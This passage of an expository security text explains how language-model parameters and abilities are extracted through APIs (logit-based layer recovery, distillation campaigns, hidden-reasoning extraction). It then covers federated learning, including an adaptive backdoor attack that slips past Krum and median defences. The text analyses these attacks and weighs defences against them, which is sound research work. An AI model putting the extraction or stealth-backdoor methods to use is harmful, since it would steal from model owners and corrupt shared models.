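A rival can copy a model's ability without seeing the parameters behind it. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, until its score on a standard set of school maths problems rose from 4.0 to 44.6 percent. They treated the improved model as a secret "teacher" and tried to pass its new ability to a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", using only what an interface might reveal.

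| What the student learned from | Share of the teacher's improvement gained |
|---|---|
| The teacher's scores for the likeliest next tokens | 12% |
| The teacher's scores for all possible next tokens | 56% |
| Solutions written by the teacher | 96% |

The student that learned from all the scores closed 99 percent of the gap between its next-token probabilities and the teacher's, by the usual measure, but gained only slightly more than half of the improvement. A likely reason is that the scores covered only the text of the problems, whereas the written solutions showed each step towards an answer. In a similar test on programming, students that learned from scores gained 44 to 46 percent of the improvement, while learning from the teacher's written code brought them up to the teacher's level.

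This was an easy case, because teacher and student began as the same small model and the ability was narrow. A company trying to catch up with a leading model has to start from a different one and usually wants much broader abilities. But the experiment shows that hiding the scores does little to protect an ability if any user can get the model to write out its work.

### Recovering the last layer

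Exact parameters are much harder to get. Before 2024, attacks that recovered them worked only on small, simple networks. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) described the first attack to extract precise information about the parameters of commercial language models. The attack recovered only the last layer.

That layer is the matrix W, whose rows Wᵢ turn the hidden state h into token scores. The attack works because a model has many more tokens than its hidden state has numbers. Here is a toy model that has five tokens and a hidden state of two numbers and answers three prompts.

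| Token | Row of W | Score when h = (1, 2) | Score when h = (3, 1) | Score when h = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | (1, 2) | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The attacker sees only the scores, not W or h. The last column of scores is exactly twice the first column plus the second, a pattern that five unrelated numbers would almost never fit. It holds here because every column of scores is a weighted sum of the two columns of W, so once the attacker has two independent columns of scores, any further column is a weighted sum of those. The attacker concludes that the hidden size is 2.

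Computers round their numbers, so in practice no column is an exact mixture of the others. The attacker instead computes the singular values of the table of scores, which measure how far the columns extend in each of several perpendicular directions. For the three columns above, they are about 22.4, 3.8 and 0. Rounding would make the last one slightly more than zero, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop between values. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the number of significant singular values grew with the number of queries until it levelled off at 2,048. The method was right to within one for five of six open models. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

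The same scores reveal most of W. If the attacker puts the first two columns of scores side by side, the tokens get the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4), (0, 5) and (5, 5). These are not the true rows, but they equal W · G, where G is an unknown 2 × 2 matrix made up of the first two hidden states. Relations between tokens survive the change. Row 3 is the sum of rows 1 and 2 in both versions, for example. More queries can't pin down G, because a model with the last layer W · G and the hidden state G⁻¹h would produce the same scores:

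(W · G) · (G⁻¹h) = W · h

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial interface that returned all the scores. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By combining these two features, the researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores a few tokens at a time. OpenAI gave them permission beforehand and confirmed that the sizes they found were correct.

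| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers recovered the layer itself only for ada and babbage. After the best linear adjustment, the recovered weights differed from the real ones by less than 0.0007 on average. For comparison, random weights were off by about 0.02 in their tests on open models.

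The practical loss was small. The hidden size roughly indicates a model's total size, which OpenAI had kept secret, but the researchers saw no immediate use for the layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers. They warned every provider they knew to be vulnerable, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other defences, the researchers suggested forbidding customers to adjust scores and see log-probabilities in the same request, since having both made the attack about ten times cheaper. Such restrictions remove features that some honest customers use.

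### What the likeliest tokens leave open

An interface might return only the K highest scores, and not let customers adjust them. Nie and colleagues worked out how much uncertainty this leaves about a single answer. In the toy model, the second prompt gives the scores 3, 1, 4, 5 and 5. If K is 2, the customer sees only the two 5s and knows that each of the three hidden scores is at most 5. If the hidden scores are all very low, those three tokens have almost no chance of coming next. If they are all 5, the five tokens are equally likely, and the hidden ones have a 60 percent chance between them. The customer can't rule out either case. In general, the most probability that the hidden tokens could have is

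U = M · e^τ / (Z + M · e^τ)

where M is the number of hidden tokens, τ the lowest visible score, and Z the sum of e^score over the visible tokens. Nie and colleagues prove that U is also the greatest possible distance between two distributions that both fit what the customer saw. Distance here means the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of tokens.

Log-probabilities reveal much more than raw scores. In the example, the customer would learn that each visible token has a probability of 39.7 percent, and would be uncertain only about how the hidden tokens share the remaining 20.7 percent. On the maths model with K = 20, the average uncertainty was 0.908 for raw scores but only 0.176 for log-probabilities. Showing 100 raw scores instead of 20 reduced the uncertainty only to 0.809. For an owner who wants to hide the distribution, the kind of number the interface returns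 therefore matters more than how many it returns.

These limits apply to one answer at a time. Nie and colleagues leave open how much an attacker could gain by choosing each prompt based on earlier answers. They also cite a proof that an attacker who can see full probabilities can efficiently learn the behaviour of any language model whose table of log-probabilities has a simple structure like the toy model's. Earlier work suggests that real models come close to having this structure.

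### Which attention layers queries can reveal

The other recent advance concerns attention, the step in which a transformer combines the vectors of several tokens into a weighted average. The simplest form has a single "head", with a matrix W that determines the weights and a vector v that turns the average into one output number. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) proved that an attacker who can choose the input vectors and read the output can recover W and v exactly. With vectors of length two, the attack begins as follows.

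1. The attacker sends a single vector x. It gets all the weight, so the output is x · v. Sending (1, 0) and then (0, 1) reveals the two entries of v. Suppose they are 2 and 1.
2. The attacker sends (2, 0) and (1, 0) together. Alone, they would produce 4 and 2. If the output is 3.5, the first vector must have a weight of 0.75, because 0.75 · 4 + 0.25 · 2 = 3.5.
3. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 mean that the two attention scores differ by log 3, or about 1.10. For these inputs, the difference is the top-left entry of W.

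Similar queries recover the other entries. For vectors of length d, the full attack needs d + d² queries, or about a million if d is 1,000. If W has a low rank r, as it usually does in practice, a different method needs only on the order of r · d queries. The attack still works when the outputs contain small errors, under some conditions on the size of the parameters.

Real transformers have several heads per layer and add up their results. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that queries can't determine the parameters of such a layer in general. For example, if two heads always assign the same weights, and their values of v are 2 and 3 in some position, the layer behaves exactly as it would with 1 and 4. This ambiguity protects the exact parameters but not the layer's behaviour, because a thief could use either version.

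The theoretical setting is still far from that of commercial services, where customers can send only tokens and see only the output of dozens of layers. Shared inference is somewhat closer, because the owner of one machine can send any vectors to the next, but the attack would also require access to the next machine's output.

### The traffic that companies reported

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. In 2026 American companies and agencies accused Chinese competitors of distilling American models without permission on an industrial scale. They made claims about the traffic to the American models and who was behind it, and claimed that it improved the competitors' models. The evidence is strongest for the claims about traffic.

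In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it blamed on DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of much larger campaigns, first in a letter to US lawmakers, which Lawfare described, and then in its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026). The local station WDEZ carried the report's main figures. On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract "protected reasoning", the record of a model's working that OpenAI withholds from customers. The OpenAI figures below come from CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

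| Accuser and date of disclosure | Company accused | Traffic | Accounts or users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Included above |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Included above |
| Anthropic, letter to lawmakers | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges, April 22 to June 5 | Over 25,000 |
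| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July | Over 3,500 |
| OpenAI, September | Moonshot AI, for a "core cluster" | 16,000 prompts on July 24 and 25 | 4,000, rising to 15,000 by July 28 |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made broader accusations in a joint US cybersecurity advisory on September 8. They named StepFun and Z.AI as well as the four companies in the table, and described billions of tokens extracted from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

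A company can accurately count the requests in its logs, but deciding which belong to a distillation campaign takes judgement, and outsiders can't check the result. One of Anthropic's examples is a prompt that any customer might send, asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In OpenAI's case, 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts, an average of only four each, so the typical user would not have stood out by volume.

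Some heavy use has purposes other than copying the model. The agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for ordinary software development. This may have broken Anthropic's rules, but it is not the same as training a model on Claude's answers.

Some campaigns do more than collect answers to imitate. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades to train its own model by rewarding the responses that score well. The new model then learns to produce responses that Claude would grade highly, without necessarily copying Claude's sentences.

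The prompts used in a distillation campaign may contain personal data. According to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), Anthropic's September report also accused DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot and others of misusing user data, and alleged that Chinese models had leaked their Chinese users' data to Claude for distillation. If this is true, messages that people sent to one company's chatbot ended up with a foreign competitor, so an attack on model secrecy also violated the privacy of the attacker's own users.

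### Who was behind it

Anthropic attributes each of its February cases to a specific laboratory with "high confidence", based on IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of the MiniMax traffic matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, nearly half of the traffic switched to it within 24 hours.

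This is more specific than most public accusations of this kind, and several independent clues pointing to the same company are hard to explain by chance. But Anthropic described the evidence without publishing it, so readers have to trust a company that competes with those it accuses. OpenAI's disclosure to the US House committee on China, which according to Just Security described DeepSeek employees writing code to access American models, gives some support. But OpenAI is also a competitor, and the two companies share information about distillation.

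OpenAI's attribution of the July campaign is weaker. The company blames people working on behalf of Moonshot for the core cluster, but is unsure whether all the activity is related. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot and declined to share more "for security reasons". Withholding such details may be sensible, since they would help the next attacker, but it leaves the public with little evidence for judging the claim.

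The replies that reached the press mostly dispute the accusations in general terms. Caixin reported that China's commerce ministry called the US government's claims baseless in fact and law. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment from the state-run Global Times when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The expert interviewed for the article, Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, attributed the accusations to American anxiety about losing technological dominance. That is a claim about motive, and Anthropic could have a commercial motive and still be right about who sent the requests.

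### Did it improve the rival models?

The agencies make the strongest claim, calling distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy and saying that it greatly shortens development and reduces its cost. Anthropic similarly attributes a significant part of its rivals' progress to abilities extracted from American models. The experiment with school maths problems makes it plausible that distillation helps, but neither the experiment nor the volume of traffic shows how much it helped any particular Chinese model. A modest number of well-chosen solutions can teach a narrow skill, and a developer may discard most of what it collects.

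A direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the disputed data, but only the accused companies could do this. Outsiders might look for Claude's characteristic phrasing in a rival model, but the web now contains so much text written by Claude that the model could have learned it from that text.

The dates in the agencies' advisory are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, while R1 came out in early 2025, as the advisory notes. DeepSeek could have used the newer models for later versions of V3, but then the stated period is wrong. The mistake suggests that the agencies were careless in connecting particular American models to particular Chinese ones, though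 it doesn't show that the campaign never happened.

The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. If Anthropic's count of 150,000 exchanges with Claude is typical, DeepSeek can't have paid much for the answers. At ten cents each, those exchanges would cost $15,000. The agencies' point makes more sense if they mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data without American models, which is much harder to estimate.

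The most disputed case involves Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xian. By Xian's dates, Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to train a new frontier model in 15 days.

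Xian's argument counts against the idea that Moonshot used Fable's answers to build K3 from the start. It is weaker if Moonshot added them in a final round of fine-tuning, which can be quick, and it fails if Moonshot had access to Fable before July 1. It also doesn't address older models, and the agencies list more than a dozen that they believe Moonshot distilled. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models. Shen reported that several AI experts also complained that US officials had offered no justification for their claims about K3.

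### Is distillation theft?

Shen quotes two US officials who use the language of theft. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke of "stealing proprietary US technology", and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, spoke of "a heist". Someone who broke into a company's servers and took the weights would certainly be stealing a secret, but it is less clear what someone steals by asking a model millions of questions and keeping the answers.

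Trade-secret law generally protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that the owner makes a reasonable effort to keep secret. A model's weights can meet both conditions, but its ordinary answers hardly can, because the company sells them to anyone who pays, and customers may read, store and usually publish them. Copyright offers little help either because, according to the experts in Shen's article, a model's output is not copyrighted.

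The companies could respond that the secret is the whole collection of answers. A single answer reveals almost nothing, but millions of them together can transfer an ability that cost a great deal to develop. But US trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, which includes learning from a product by studying it. It prohibits obtaining a secret by misrepresentation, and Anthropic describes the accounts as fraudulent. Lying to get an account, though, is trade-secret theft only if the account provides something secret. If it provides the same answers that every customer gets, the better description is breach of contract, and perhaps fraud.

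This argument does not apply to information that the company was trying to hide. OpenAI withholds its models' protected reasoning from all customers, so it has a better trade-secret claim over the July campaign than any company has over ordinary answers, however many a competitor collects. It also has a better claim over the hidden sizes that it asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish. OpenAI itself described the July campaign as a violation of its terms of service, and stressed that the operators had not broken its encryption, compromised a database or gained direct access to stored conversations.

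A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) objects to the label "intellectual property theft" because distillation is widely accepted in the industry. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate, so the dispute is about permission. Fortune (2026) set Anthropic's accusations beside the company's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors, who alleged that it had downloaded their books in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models. A developer that defends learning from other people's books cannot easily call it theft when others learn from its model's answers. In both cases, the more convincing complaint is about how the developer got the material, whether through pirate libraries or false accounts.

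The five hospitals could use a contract to forbid their customers to train models on the summaries they buy. This would give the hospitals a clearer claim than trade-secret law does, if they could find out who had broken the contract. It would not bind a company that got the summaries from a customer and had never agreed to the contract.

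## Checking updates that must stay hidden

The five hospitals want their server to stop a malicious member from corrupting the model, but they don't want it to see anyone's update, because updates can reveal patients' notes. Secure aggregation keeps the updates private by showing the server only their sum. But the server then can't use a median or Krum to detect an attacker or limit the attacker's influence, because both methods need the individual updates.

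### Masks that cancel

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1. Before the hospitals send them, each pair secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask. A and B choose 10, A and C choose 3, and B and C choose 6. In each pair, one hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +10, +3 | 17 |
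| B | 7 | −10, +6 | 3 |
| C | 1 | −3, −6 | −8 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server adds up what it receives and gets 12, the true sum, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Real systems use numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. With numbers from 0 to 99, C would send 92, and the total of 112 would wrap around to 12. If a mask is equally likely to be any of these numbers, so is the number that a hospital sends, which therefore reveals nothing by itself. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) describes this protocol, with a separate mask for every entry of the update.

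If C's connection fails after it has agreed on its masks, the server receives only 17 and 3. Their sum is 20, of which 11 comes from the updates of A and B and 9 from the masks they share with C. Each hospital prepares for this with secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a certain number of pieces recover it and fewer reveal nothing. C could hide the mask 3 as the starting height of a random line, y = 3 + 5x, and give A the point at x = 1, which is 8, and B the point at x = 2, which is 13. Either point alone fits a line with any starting height, but the two together determine the line. In the 2016 protocol, more than half of the participants must combine their pieces to recover a secret.

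C may also be slow instead of absent. If the server has already recovered C's masks when the −8 arrives, it can compute −8 + 3 + 6 and learn that C's update was 1. To prevent this, each hospital adds a private mask to its update and splits that mask into pieces too. The others then help the server remove either a hospital's private mask or its pairwise masks, but never both. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), this protocol protects N participants against T colluders and survives D dropouts as long as N − D > T. Five hospitals that want protection against two colluders can therefore lose up to two members in a round.

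This coordination requires much more communication in large groups. In the scheme from *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026), every participant sends every other participant a key the same length as the update. Five hospitals would exchange 20 keys, while 10,000 phones would exchange almost 100 million.

### What the sum still reveals

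The masks protect individual updates but not their sum. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) explains that the other participants' contributions hide each participant's update within the sum. This protection is strong with thousands of phones but weaker with three hospitals, where A can subtract its own 4 from the total of 12 and learn that B and C sent 8 between them. If B tells A that it sent 7, A can work out that C sent 1.

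Sums from several rounds reveal more than a single sum. If the total is 14 when all five hospitals take part and 9 in the next round without D, D's update was probably about 5, unless the other hospitals' updates changed a lot. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) showed that simple linear models can infer properties of individual participants from sums over changing groups. Participants cannot detect this attack, because the attacker only analyses what the protocol reveals anyway.

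Secure aggregation also does not prevent leaks from the finished model. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), a medical study that used secure aggregation, notes this limitation for its own published results and tests them separately for membership inference.

### The argument for a conflict

The case that privacy and integrity conflict here has three steps:

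1. Robust aggregation must compare individual updates.
2. Secure aggregation hides individual updates.
3. Therefore, no system can have both.

*SAFELearning* (2021) warns that an attacker can submit any parameters if nobody can see them. This is true of the simplest systems, in which the server learns only the sum of the updates. But some defences check each update separately or compare only small groups. And although secure aggregation prevents the server from comparing individual updates, other protocols can compare them without showing them to anyone.

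### Proofs about a single update

Participants can check a number without seeing it. Suppose a hospital must submit either 0 or 1, and the others hold secret shares of its number b. They jointly compute b(1 − b) and reveal only the result. If b is 0 or 1, the result is 0, and they learn only that the number is valid. If the hospital cheated and submitted 7, the result is −42, and they reject the submission.

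The same test can enforce a size limit. If a hospital submits four numbers that all pass, and the others combine them as 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀, the result must be a whole number between 0 and 15. Other systems use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about a hidden number is true without revealing anything more. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) reviews several earlier systems that add checks of this kind to secure aggregation, including EIFFeL and AlphaFL.

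A size limit can greatly reduce the damage E can do to a plain average. If the four honest hospitals average 1.0 and every update must lie between −2 and 2, the worst E can do is send −2, which lowers the mean to 0.4. This check does not compare updates with each other, so premise 1 does not hold for all defences.

The limit is still a weaker defence than a median, which would have stayed at 1.0. It must also be loose enough to accept updates from honest hospitals with unusual patients, so E can send an update right at the limit in every round. Touat and colleagues call the checks in EIFFeL and AlphaFL heuristic, in contrast to rules with a formal guarantee of robustness. A proof about an update's size also doesn't show how a hospital produced it, so E could train on deliberately mislabelled notes and truthfully prove that the resulting update is small.

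### Group tests

Another approach, *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023), adapts group testing, which laboratories use to find a few infected people by testing pooled samples. The server uses secure aggregation to get one sum of updates for each of several overlapping groups of participants, and tests each resulting model on a small set of its own examples. It then uses the pattern of good and bad results to work out which participants most likely caused the bad ones.

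Suppose one group consists of A, B and D, and the other of B, C and E. If only the second group's model performs badly, A, B and D pass the test, and the bad update came from C or E. More groups would narrow it down further, but each new sum reduces privacy. If the server also got the total for all five hospitals from the same round, it could add the two group sums and subtract the total. The result would be B's update, because B is the only hospital in both groups.

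Xhemrishi and colleagues proved that the group sums give the same privacy as secure aggregation over r participants, where r is the smallest number of participants involved in any combination made by adding and subtracting the group sums. Their main design put 15 participants in eight groups of four and had r = 4. The proof covers only the group sums, so the server would have to recalculate r if it also collected a total from that round.

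In one experiment, five of the 15 participants labelled all their horse pictures as deer. Without a defence, the trained model mistook 38.4 percent of horses for deer. One round of group testing reduced this to 5.3 percent, compared with 3.7 percent when the server knew from the start whom to exclude. The model's overall accuracy fell from 78.1 to 76.5 percent.

Group testing worked less well on images of skin lesions, where participants' data differed more. Five attackers labelled melanomas as harmless moles. Group testing reduced the share of melanomas misclassified as moles from 38.7 to 17.7 percent, but it also lowered the model's accuracy, averaged over all types of lesion, from 60.3 to 54.9 percent, because it excluded too many honest participants. Another version, which removed only as many participants as it estimated to be malicious, kept accuracy at 61.4 percent, but 22.7 percent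 of melanomas were still misclassified as moles.

Group testing is therefore a compromise between privacy and integrity. It works better with 15 participants than with five, because groups of two or three hospitals hide very little about each hospital's update.

### Small, well-aimed updates

All these defences assume that a harmful update looks different from an honest one, by itself or in its effect on a group. McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025), in *Stealth by Conformity*, tested an attacker who tries to look normal. One of ten participants wanted to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that would make the shared model misclassify any picture of a certain class with a small white square in the corner.

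In each round, the attacker trains a few small models of its own, some with the backdoor and some without, and uses them to judge whether the latest shared model contains the backdoor. If it doesn't, the server probably rejected the attacker's last update, so the attacker keeps the next one closer to the shared model. If it does, the attacker makes the backdoor stronger. The attacker doesn't need access to the server or to other participants' updates.

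The table shows how often the backdoor worked on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

| Aggregation rule | Ordinary backdoor attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 50.6% | Not tested |
| Median | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| MultiKrum | 1.4% | 83.0% |
| Krum | 3.1% | 100% |

Krum did worse against the adaptive attack than a plain average did against the ordinary one. Krum adopts a single participant's update, so an attacker whose update is chosen controls the next model entirely. The median did much better, and on a dataset of clothing images the adaptive attack was slightly less successful against it than the ordinary attack was. The researchers tried three ways of measuring closeness and, for each rule, reported the one that worked best for the attacker.

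The servers in these experiments could see every update, so hiding updates did not cause the failure. The attack would probably also pass a size check, because it keeps its updates close to the shared model. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, acknowledge that even a strict limit on how far attackers can shift each step may not stop an attack that achieves its purpose while barely shifting any step. They also note that the median's worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of parameters. A protocol that computes a median in secret will have the same weakness.

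### Giskard finds a median by counting

Secure multi-party computation lets parties compute a function of their inputs without showing them to each other. Secure aggregation is the special case in which the function is a sum. In principle the function could instead be a median, which would let the hospitals aggregate updates robustly without anyone seeing them.

Checking hidden updates takes a lot of computation and communication. To add two secret-shared numbers, each party adds its own shares. Multiplying them requires messages between the parties, and comparing them takes many multiplications. Computing an ordinary median requires sorting all the updates, which takes a great many comparisons. Giskard, the protocol that Touat and colleagues published in 2026, avoids sorting by using a series of yes-or-no questions for each parameter.

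1. The protocol announces a number p in the middle of the range of possible values.
2. Each participant checks on its own machine whether its value is at most p, writes 1 for yes or 0 for no, and sends out secret shares of this answer.
3. The parties holding the shares check that b(1 − b) = 0. They replace any invalid answer with 0.
4. They add up the hidden answers, add random noise, and reveal only the noisy count.
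5. If more than half of the participants answered yes, the median is at most p. Otherwise it is larger. Either way, half of the range remains, and the protocol repeats the steps with a new p.

This example uses the honest updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, E's update of 10, and a range from −16 to 16. Without noise, the first five questions give these results.

| Is your value at most... | Yes answers | Remaining range |
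|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 16 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 to 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 to 1 |

After ten questions, the range has narrowed to about 0.97 to 1, close to the true median of 1.0. E can lie in every answer but cannot change any count by more than one. Participants make the comparisons themselves before encrypting anything, so the protocol only has to check and add the hidden answers.

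Giskard adds noise because hiding a computation does not hide its result. If the hospitals computed Krum this way, they would still publish one hospital's complete update. The noise added to each count is Gaussian with variance K/(2ρ), where K is the number of counts to be revealed and ρ is the privacy measure that Google also reported for its Spanish keyboard model. With Google's value of ρ = 0.81, ten counts for a single parameter require noise with a standard deviation of about 2.5. A million parameters require ten million counts in every round, which raises the standard deviation to about 2,500. That much noise would be tolerable in a count of a million phones, but it would make a count of five hospitals meaningless.

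Giskard spreads the work across a tree of small, randomly chosen committees of participants. Each committee adds up the hidden answers from its part of the tree and passes on shares of the result, and only the top committee reveals a noisy total. The protocol tolerates malicious participants only if they make up less than a quarter of the total. The median could withstand almost half, but the committees must correct false shares, even after multiplying shares together, which requires a larger honest majority. The security proof also assumes that the attacker chooses which participants to corrupt before the protocol begins, and so cannot target members of an important committee.

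Touat and colleagues describe experiments with up to a million participants, but calculated the amount of communication at that scale from formulas, using an implementation of the protocol's parts. With a million participants, 10 percent of them malicious, the busiest participant would have to send and receive 1.99 terabytes to find the median of one parameter. Generating the noise accounts for almost 90 percent of this. The total rises from 146 gigabytes if 5 percent are malicious to 3.09 petabytes if 20 percent are, because a larger malicious share requires larger committees.

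Giskard still reduces the workload compared with giving all the work to a single committee, by a factor of up to 722 if 1 percent of participants are malicious and about 14 if 20 percent are. But the workload is proportional to the number of parameters. At 1.99 terabytes per parameter, the busiest participant would have to handle about two exabytes in every round for a model with a million parameters, so a federation of a million phones could not train a neural network this way.

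The training experiments were much smaller and used no encryption, so they test Giskard's median and noise but not the whole protocol. With 100 participants, 25 of them malicious, Giskard's median reached 96 percent accuracy on handwritten digits under one strong attack when participants' data differed moderately. When nearly half of the participants held images of mostly one digit, accuracy fell to 18 percent. Another rule, CAF, still reached 97 percent, but its calculations are too complex to be practical on secret shares. Hiding the updates therefore limits which rules can be used, and federations whose members hold very different data may need one of the excluded rules.

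Five hospitals would not need committees, since all five could take part in every step. The same requirement that fewer than a quarter be malicious would allow one attacker, but any two hospitals could pool their shares and reconstruct everyone's updates. The hospitals would also have to omit Giskard's noise or accept much weaker privacy in what they reveal.

### RAIN uses two servers and a trusted reference

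*RAIN* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead by giving the computation to two servers and simplifying the updates. Each participant adds noise to its update and keeps only the sign of each entry, +1 or −1, so an attacker gains nothing by sending large numbers. The participant then splits each sign into two random-looking shares, one for each server. For example, if numbers wrap around to 0 at 101, +1 could be split into 40 and 62, which add up to 102 and wrap around to 1.

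The servers shuffle the hidden updates so that they can't be linked to particular participants. They then count how many signs in each update differ from a reference direction derived from about a hundred trusted public examples. Updates that agree with the reference get more weight, and those that disagree too much get none. On the handwritten digits, each participant sent only 25.3 kilobytes per round.

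In the tests, RAIN kept an accuracy of about 80 percent on this dataset even when 90 percent of participants were malicious. The proof that no rule can bound the error once attackers are in the majority applies only to rules that use the updates alone, and RAIN also uses trusted examples. If these examples represent the participants' data poorly, as a hundred general notes might for a children's hospital, RAIN could reject honest updates.

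The 80 percent figure comes from the attacks that Li and colleagues tried and is not a general guarantee. RAIN rejects an update only if its disagreement with the reference exceeds a cut-off at or above the median, so it accepts at least half of the updates. When 90 percent of participants are malicious, at least 40 percent of all participants are therefore attackers whose updates RAIN accepts, and the result depends on honest updates getting more weight than theirs.

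There also seems to be a mistake in the shuffle. Li and colleagues write that neither server learns the final order, but in the printed algorithm both servers generate their shuffles from the same shared seed, so each could work out the other's. If the two shuffles differ, one server's share of hospital A's update would be paired with the other server's share of hospital B's, and the sum would be meaningless. The shares would still hide individual updates, but the design relies on the shuffle to strengthen its differential privacy guarantee, so the shuffle needs repair.

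RAIN's privacy also depends on the two servers not working together. If they do, they can reconstruct every participant's signs, leaving only the noise each participant added as protection. The assumption could be reasonable if two separately managed organisations run the servers, such as a cloud company and an independent auditor.

### Trusted hardware enclaves

An enclave is a sealed part of a processor that hides data even from the machine's owner. Participants can encrypt their updates so that only a particular program inside the enclave can read them. The program can then compute a median, run Krum or apply CAF at almost the usual speed, and release only the result. Enclaves therefore avoid most of the overhead of secure multi-party computation.

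This works only if participants know which program the processor has loaded. They get evidence through attestation, in which the processor computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that belongs to that chip. Before sending anything, each participant checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a published program's. Attestation cannot show that the program is safe, so somebody still has to read the code and confirm that it produces the same fingerprint.

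*Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google uses this method in Gboard to find popular new words. A phone encrypts its words and attaches a list of the processing steps it permits. A key service, which runs in its own enclave, releases the decryption key only to those steps. The service also prevents anyone from repeating an analysis many times to average out the noise. Google publishes the code and records the software's signatures in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and phones check the log before they upload.

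The system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, with a differential privacy guarantee of ε = ln 3 per phone per week. Ignoring δ, a membership inference attack with a 1 percent false positive rate can correctly identify at most about 3 percent of participants from a week's results, because e^ε = 3. Google's earlier method guaranteed only ε = 10 per day against a server that looked at individual phones' messages.

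A later deployment processes far more revealing data. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google analyses transcripts from users of Recorder, its voice-recording app, who have agreed to help improve it. A language model inside the enclave assigns each transcript to a topic, and only noisy totals leave the enclave, with ε = 1 per user in the published example. The guarantee holds whatever analysts ask the model, because the noise would hide the answer even if they wrote a question to single out one person.

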